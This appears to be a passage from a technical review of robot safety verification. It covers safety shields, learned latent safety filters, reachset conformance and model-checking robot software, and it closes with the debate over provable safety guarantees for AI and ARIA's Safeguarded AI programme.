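The person may still touch the arm once it has stopped, and the proof no longer holds if the cameras lose track of a hand. Thumm and Althoff tested their shield in simulation with recorded human movements, so their study does not show how well it would work with cameras on a factory floor. *General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, SARA-shield, which has run on a real arm. It allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below the pain or injury limit for the body part involved, and in experiments it slowed the arm enough to stay within these limits. Kinetic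 energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm at half speed has a quarter of the energy, and the robot can often keep working where the earlier shield would stop it.

### Filters learned from camera images

Distances and speeds are enough to define a collision, but not a spill. To prove that an arm will not spill sweets from an open bag, an engineer would need equations for the bag, the sweets and the gripper. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn a substitute from images. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how the list changes with each action. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative when a failure such as a spill is visible. A second network learns a value function $V$ from the world model's predictions:

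$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes the learning converge. If an action would lead to a state whose value is too low, the filter replaces it with the learned safety policy's action.

The formula resembles Hamilton-Jacobi reachability but provides no proof, because a learned model replaces the equations of motion, an average over predicted outcomes replaces the worst-case disturbance, and the network only approximates $V$. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances".

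They measured the effect of these approximations on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives a reference solution. The filter, which received camera images and the car's heading, misclassified 2.4% of states, including 0.3% that were unsafe but misclassified as safe. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which a safe manoeuvre existed. A network trained in the same way but with access to the true state succeeded from 246, so some of the failures came from the learning method.

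The team trained the filter on a physical Franka arm with 1,300 recorded movements, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They then ran a deliberately poor policy, which lifts the bag by its closed end, 15 times with the filter and 15 times without. It spilled sweets in 4 runs with the filter and 11 without. Three of the four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. A good policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

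The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with some bags of another brand, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. In one case it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The new bags looked similar enough to the camera, but the world model had never learned how they move.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure at run time by showing the filter an image of it. In the experiments, a robot arm swept small objects across a table and had to keep them out of the region shown in the image. In 30 replayed movements, the objects came too close to the region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The system's statistical guarantee covers only the similarity measure, which conformal prediction ensures will recognise at least 90% of the states that the user would call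 failures. The filter bases its decisions on the value function, which this guarantee does not cover, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small.

In November 2026, Li also applied such filters to a humanoid in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), using a Unitree G1, which is 1.32 m tall and has 29 joints. The filter corrects only the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the manufacturer's software controls the legs. The robot had to walk past a plastic bin in ten set-ups, and without a filter it hit the bin every time. Li tested each filter before and after further training on 157 recordings from the real robot.

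| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions before further training | Collisions afterwards | Goal reached without collision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These filters used learned features of the images or laser scans but no world model. Adding a world model that predicts one step ahead reduced collisions with the camera-only filter from five to four and did not change the collision rates of the other two filters. Using the laser scanner, which measures distance directly, reduced collisions much more. But one collision in ten runs is consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%, so the trials give no useful upper limit on the risk.

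### Hazards that a camera cannot show

An engineer who builds a POMDP lists the hidden variables, so the robot can maintain a belief about them, but a world model learns its variables from training data and may miss a hidden quantity. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with temperature as the hidden quantity. A Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72 °C. The arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with a filter trained on colour images, but lifted it every time with a filter that also received thermal images.

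A simple classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly as safe or unsafe, but largely because most were safe. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an image reduces uncertainty about the label, and found a reduction of 22% for colour images and 80% for thermal images.

They then trained a third model that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the thermal images. With this filter, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it had no thermal camera while operating. The model had learned from the extra training that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it could not determine the temperature at any given moment, so the arm lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

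In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, so the hazard became visible only when it was too late. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues applied conformal prediction to these 50 spills to set a stricter threshold, aiming to let through only about 12% of the movements that spill rice. The colour filter now had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow movements with a predicted probability of up to 24%.

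| | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pouring motion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Colour camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both filters came close to the target for spills, but the colour filter did so by blocking most pouring motions, including 41 of 50 with an empty bottle. Calibration made it block more motions but did not help it distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

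### Comparing the guarantees

| Robot | Guarantee | State | Treatment of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service robot | Highest probability of completing the task, for the given MDP | 10,976 discrete states in the delivery task | Position assumed known, doors revealed by a check that is assumed correct |
| Car | Never causes a collision if others obey the rules | A few continuous variables per road user | Hidden areas may contain any legal road user, sensor errors stay within bounds |
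| Arm with verified stop | At rest before a person can reach it | 14 variables for seven joints, along one movement | Person's position known within bounds |
| Arm or humanoid with learned filter | None for the whole system | 98,304 numbers per image in the bag experiment | Only what the images and the training data reveal |

The car and the arm with a verified stop have the strongest guarantees, because these hold for every behaviour within the stated limits, but their requirements are also the simplest. The service robot's guarantee covers longer tasks, but it depends on probabilities that may be wrong and does not cover how the robot moves between two places. None of the three proofs uses a POMDP belief. The ground robot that Vasile and colleagues guided with external cameras did plan with a belief, but its success probabilities came from simulation.

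An engineer could give one arm both a verified stop to prevent collisions and a learned filter to reduce spills, but the two would sometimes conflict. Thumm and Althoff's shield treats standing still as safe, which it usually is for a person near the arm. But an arm that stops while holding a pan of wax on a hotplate lets the wax overheat.

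## When does a proof about a model hold for the machine?

Thumm and Althoff's safety proof for robot arms assumes that the cameras locate a person within a known error and that the arm brakes as the model predicts. If either assumption is false, the theorem is still correct but does not apply to the arm.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this relationship in a formula. Let $m$ be the model, $x$ the data behind it, $w$ the real system and $e$ the environment in which it operates. Then

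$$(m,x \models \hat G)\;\wedge\;\big((w,e,m,x) \models A\big)\;\Rightarrow\;(w,e \models G),$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". $\hat G$ is the guarantee proved about the model, $G$ is the corresponding guarantee for the physical system, and $A$ stands for the assumptions that connect them. A computer can check the proof of $\hat G$, but parts of $A$ are claims about the physical world, and only measurements can support those. For a robot, the assumptions concern at least five things.

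| Link | How it can fail | Usual support |
|---|---|---|
| Motion model | The brakes are weaker on a wet floor | Recordings of the robot, with a disturbance in the model large enough to explain them |
| Sensor model | The detector misses people in dark clothes | Labelled images and measured error rates |
| Specification | The rules forbid collisions but not blocking a fire exit | Review by people who know the task |
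| Software | The program loses a message that the model delivers | Model checking, and tests that compare the program with its model |
| Operating conditions | The robot moves to another building | Stated limits on its use, and monitors that run during operation |

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checks, published between 2014 and 2024. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions supported safety guarantees less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance. The true share of sensing and perception assumptions may be somewhat higher than 8.5%, because the team assigned the labels by hand and a broad category such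 as "system abstraction" can include assumptions about sensors. Authors may also have omitted some assumptions to save space.

A sensing assumption can be precise enough for an engineer to check in a robot's log. For example, Li and colleagues cite a controller by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof requires that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements be missing.

### Enlarging the model until it fits the recordings

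A safety proof requires a bound on how far the robot can deviate from its model. Engineers usually choose a model's parameters to minimise its average prediction error, which doesn't provide this bound. Reachset conformance provides it for recorded behaviour. A model is reachset conformant if every measurement in every recorded run lies inside the set of values that the model could have produced at that moment, given the same start and commands. If a measurement lies outside the set, the engineer increases the disturbance or sensor error that the model allows until the set contains it.

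Suppose an engineer models a cart with a disturbance of up to $w$ per step and a sensor error of up to $v$. After $k$ steps, the measured position can differ from the prediction by up to $kw + v$. The largest differences in the recordings are 3 cm after one step, 4 cm after two and 6 cm after three, so the model needs

$$w + v \ge 3, \qquad 2w + v \ge 4, \qquad 3w + v \ge 6.$$

The values that satisfy these conditions with the smallest total width are $w = v = 1.5$ cm. The sets then extend 3, 4.5 and 6 cm to either side of the prediction. If the engineer attributed everything to the disturbance, $w$ would have to be 3 cm and the sets would extend 3, 6 and 9 cm. Both models' sets contain all the recordings, but the tighter ones are more useful. As *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes, very large reachable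 sets make a later safety check less informative.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied this method to a six-joint Schunk arm. They recorded 33 minutes of movements to random targets and treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases per joint. They fitted six models to each joint. The simplest described only the joint's position and velocity. The most detailed also included the program that estimates the velocity, and a delay of 4 ms in each direction between the joint and the controller. All six could contain the recordings, but for the first joint this required an acceleration disturbance of 2.2 rad/s² in the simplest model and 0.76 rad/s² in the most detailed.

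Liu and colleagues next let an optimiser choose the controller's gains, which determine how strongly a joint corrects its errors, and fit the disturbances at the same time. With the models that left out the delay, it chose gains so high that the real arm became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a controller frequency of 100 rad/s, five times the value the team had set by hand, while the most detailed model led to 19 rad/s.

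The unsuitable models had all fitted the recordings, but these came from a controller with moderate gains and did not show how the arm behaves with high gains. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure. They run the new controller on the arm, check whether the new recordings still lie inside the model's sets, and fit the model again if they do not. The most detailed model passed this check after one round for all six joints. Deliberately recording unstable behaviour can endanger the arm and its operator, which limits the procedure in practice.

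### What a finite set of recordings cannot establish

No number of recordings proves that a model contains everything a robot can do. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, instead bound the probability that it contains a new run. If an engineer fits $d$ sizes, such as $w$ and $v$ for the cart, to $n$ independent runs, then at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new runs will lie inside the model with confidence

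$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

For the cart, $d$ is 2. After 500 runs, the engineer can be 96% confident that the model contains at least 99% of new runs. Models with more adjustable sizes need more data for the same result.

The runs must be independent. Liu and colleagues' test cases start 4 ms apart, so neighbouring cases are nearly identical and together provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

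The length of the runs matters too. Lützow and colleagues also used recordings of a KUKA industrial robot, with 12 state variables. From 200 half-second excerpts, their method produced models that contained about 98% of new excerpts. If each of the 120 excerpts in a minute had an independent 2% chance of leaving the model, the robot would stay inside it for the whole minute only 9% of the time. Leaving the model need not cause an accident, but a proof based on the model does not cover what happens next.

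Reachset conformance also transfers only some properties. Suppose a modeled robot stays on whichever side of a corridor it starts on, while the real robot keeps switching sides. The model allows every recorded position at the time it was recorded, so it is reachset conformant. A proof that the robot avoids some region carries over to the real robot, but a proof that it never changes sides does not. Temporal-logic formulas about the order of events need trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each whole run. In simulated tests with a pendulum and a quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models of Lützow and colleagues reproduced none of the new runs in full. Their trace-conformant models reproduced 97 to 98%, with sets of almost the same size.

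All these percentages assume that new runs come from the same conditions as the recordings. If the floor becomes slippery, the load changes or a gearbox wears out, the robot's behaviour changes and the calculated confidence no longer applies. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that involves the real system, its environment, the model and the data. An engineer can test this assumption with new data, but only for the conditions those data cover.

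The link between model and machine is even weaker for cameras. Developers usually report an average similarity score for a perception surrogate, the model that replaces the camera in a proof, but this score does not limit how differently the controller might react to a real image and a generated one. An engineer could instead apply the idea of conformance by recording real images in known states and checking whether the controller's command for each image lies within the range the verifier computed for that state. This would give a statistical bound, but again only for the places, weather and light in the recordings. Methods that validate measured perception errors at a new site also need labelled data of this kind.

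### Monitoring the assumptions

A robot can keep checking its model while it works. If the cart is more than 3 cm from its predicted position after one step, the model is wrong, and the controller can slow down or stop. This check detects a deviation only after it occurs, so the robot needs enough margin to respond. For example, a robot may not detect weak brakes until it has to brake, unless it tests them regularly at a safe distance from obstacles.

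Run-time checks are much less common in the literature than design-time proofs. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 24 use run-time verification and 130 use model checking. The number of run-time papers has grown since 2013.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the same design model for both purposes. Its monitor receives events from the robot, such as "move to waypoint 3" or "radiation level red", and rejects any event the model does not allow at that point. After an allowed event, it examines every future the model still permits and reports whether a temporal-logic property has become certain or impossible.

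The monitor was tested on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear store and must turn back if it measures high radiation. In the model, a high reading always leads to an aborted mission. Two events before the rover announced the abort, the monitor therefore reported that the mission could no longer succeed, which would give an operator time to plan another inspection. If the rover instead drove on to the next waypoint, the monitor rejected that event, and its predictions no longer applied.

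The monitor checks only the events it receives. If a broken sensor reports "green" beside a leaking container and the rover carries on, the events still fit the model. Ferrando and colleagues therefore do not claim to predict sensing or physical failures missing from the model. The method also becomes slow for large models. It took under 2 ms per event for the rover, but about 0.7 s for an artificial model with 200 densely connected states.

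Engineers have to verify what a robot does after it detects a problem. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vehicle that no longer brakes as hard as required. A monitor can detect this, and the vehicle might then brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They add that new methods must distinguish a robot that has left its intended operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly.

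### Verifying the software

A correct plan can still fail if the robot's programs exchange messages in an unexpected order. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework in which programs called nodes run at the same time and communicate by messages. A model checker can search for faults in this communication, but it needs a model of the nodes.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that produces such a model. The tool reads the robot's behaviour tree, a diagram that determines which skill runs next, from the same file the robot uses. Engineers write state machines by hand for the nodes and the surroundings. The tool converts the tree and the state machines into a network of MDPs and passes it to a statistical model checker, which simulates random runs until it can estimate a probability with the required confidence.

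Henkel and colleagues give the example of an assembly robot that may drop a block. The specification requires that the robot either finishes the move or starts a recovery in time. The estimated probability of meeting this requirement was only 0.499, because the behaviour tree checked for a fallen block before the movement but not during it, and in the model the block fell half the time. When they replaced one element of the tree with a version that keeps checking, the estimate rose to 1.

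With the tool's default settings, that estimate has a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, so a fault that occurs in fewer than 1% of runs could go undetected. The result also depends on the handwritten parts. If the model's sensor always detects a fallen block but the real gripper's sensor misses it, the repaired tree passes the check and the robot still fails.

In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues exhaustively searched a model in which five robots cross a 50 × 50 grid on intersecting routes, and each message and movement takes a specified time. For one configuration, the checker explored 19,264 states in half a second and proved that the robots in the model reach their goals without colliding. The team then ran matching ROS 2 programs in simulation five times for each configuration.

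| Configuration | Model checker | Simulated runs without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three configurations with varied speeds | no collision possible | 15 of 15 |
| All robots at 0.9 m/s, slower laser scans | collision possible | 2 of 5 |
| All robots at 0.5 m/s with equal waiting times | collision possible | 3 of 5 |
| One robot too fast for its laser scanner | collision possible | 0 of 5 |

The third row shows why an exhaustive search is useful. If 40% of runs fail, there is still an 8% chance that five test runs all succeed.

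The agreement between model and simulation is weaker evidence about physical robots, because the simulation reproduces the model's design, including its artificial laser scans, and the team kept the two consistent by hand. Both also stop the robots at a fixed distance of 0.3 m from an obstacle, whatever their speed. One configuration that passed includes a robot driving at 0.9 m/s, which would need about 0.41 m to stop with brakes of 1 m/s², even without any delay. Trinh and colleagues chose the fixed distance to keep the model simple, so their proof covers the robots' coordination but not their braking. Memory also limited the size of the models they could check. Ten robots on a larger grid produced 434,615 states, and longer paths or more robots exhausted the laptop's 16 GB.

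### Testing the whole robot instead

An engineer can also skip the model and test the complete robot. If it fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, it completes $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is 0.049. After 300 failure-free runs, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is the formula of Lützow and colleagues with $d = 1$, and it too applies only to the conditions of the test.

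Testing covers the motors, sensors and software together, including faults that nobody thought to model. It becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that may have at most one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without an accident, or 125 days of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles. The vehicles would be on the road unverified during that time, and a significant software change could require starting again.

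A robot with a safety proof may still need as much testing as one without. Suppose that a robot is safe whenever five assumptions hold, and that tests have shown each to hold in at least 99% of runs. By Boole's inequality, at least 95% of runs are safe, which is a weaker result than 300 failure-free runs of the whole robot would give. The proof helps when the assumptions are easier to test than the safety of the whole robot. An engineer can measure a robot's braking distance hundreds of times in a day, on several kinds of floor, but might wait months for a child to run out in front of it. If the brakes are twice as strong as the proof requires, that margin also protects against conditions somewhat worse than those tested.

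### The dispute over physical guarantees

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In their framework, a world model, which can be handwritten or learned, describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

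Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can make such models accurate enough for strong guarantees about the physical world, and that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. The experiments with robot arms give some support to this argument. A model that agreed with 33 minutes of recordings still led to an unstable controller, and the KUKA models covered half a second at a time. Leahy and colleagues make the related point that designers cannot model aspects of an environment they do not know about, so they have to rely on expectations of what could happen.

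However, a safety proof does not always need an accurate model. The braking condition of Mitsch and colleagues holds for any robot whose brakes achieve at least a stated deceleration, however those brakes work. The verifier for cars allows for every legal movement by other drivers instead of predicting what they will do. In both cases, the engineer replaces a detailed prediction with a bound on a few measurable quantities. Nobody has a short list of such quantities for spilling sweets from a bag, or for the large-scale harms from AI that concern both Dalrymple and Dickson.

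A system can also fall back on a simpler, verified behaviour when observations contradict its model, as long as it detects the contradiction in time and a safe fallback exists. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop proofs that hold relative to a world model. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses such models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. Like a robot's shield, a gatekeeper would be only as reliable as its model of the surroundings in which the other system operates.
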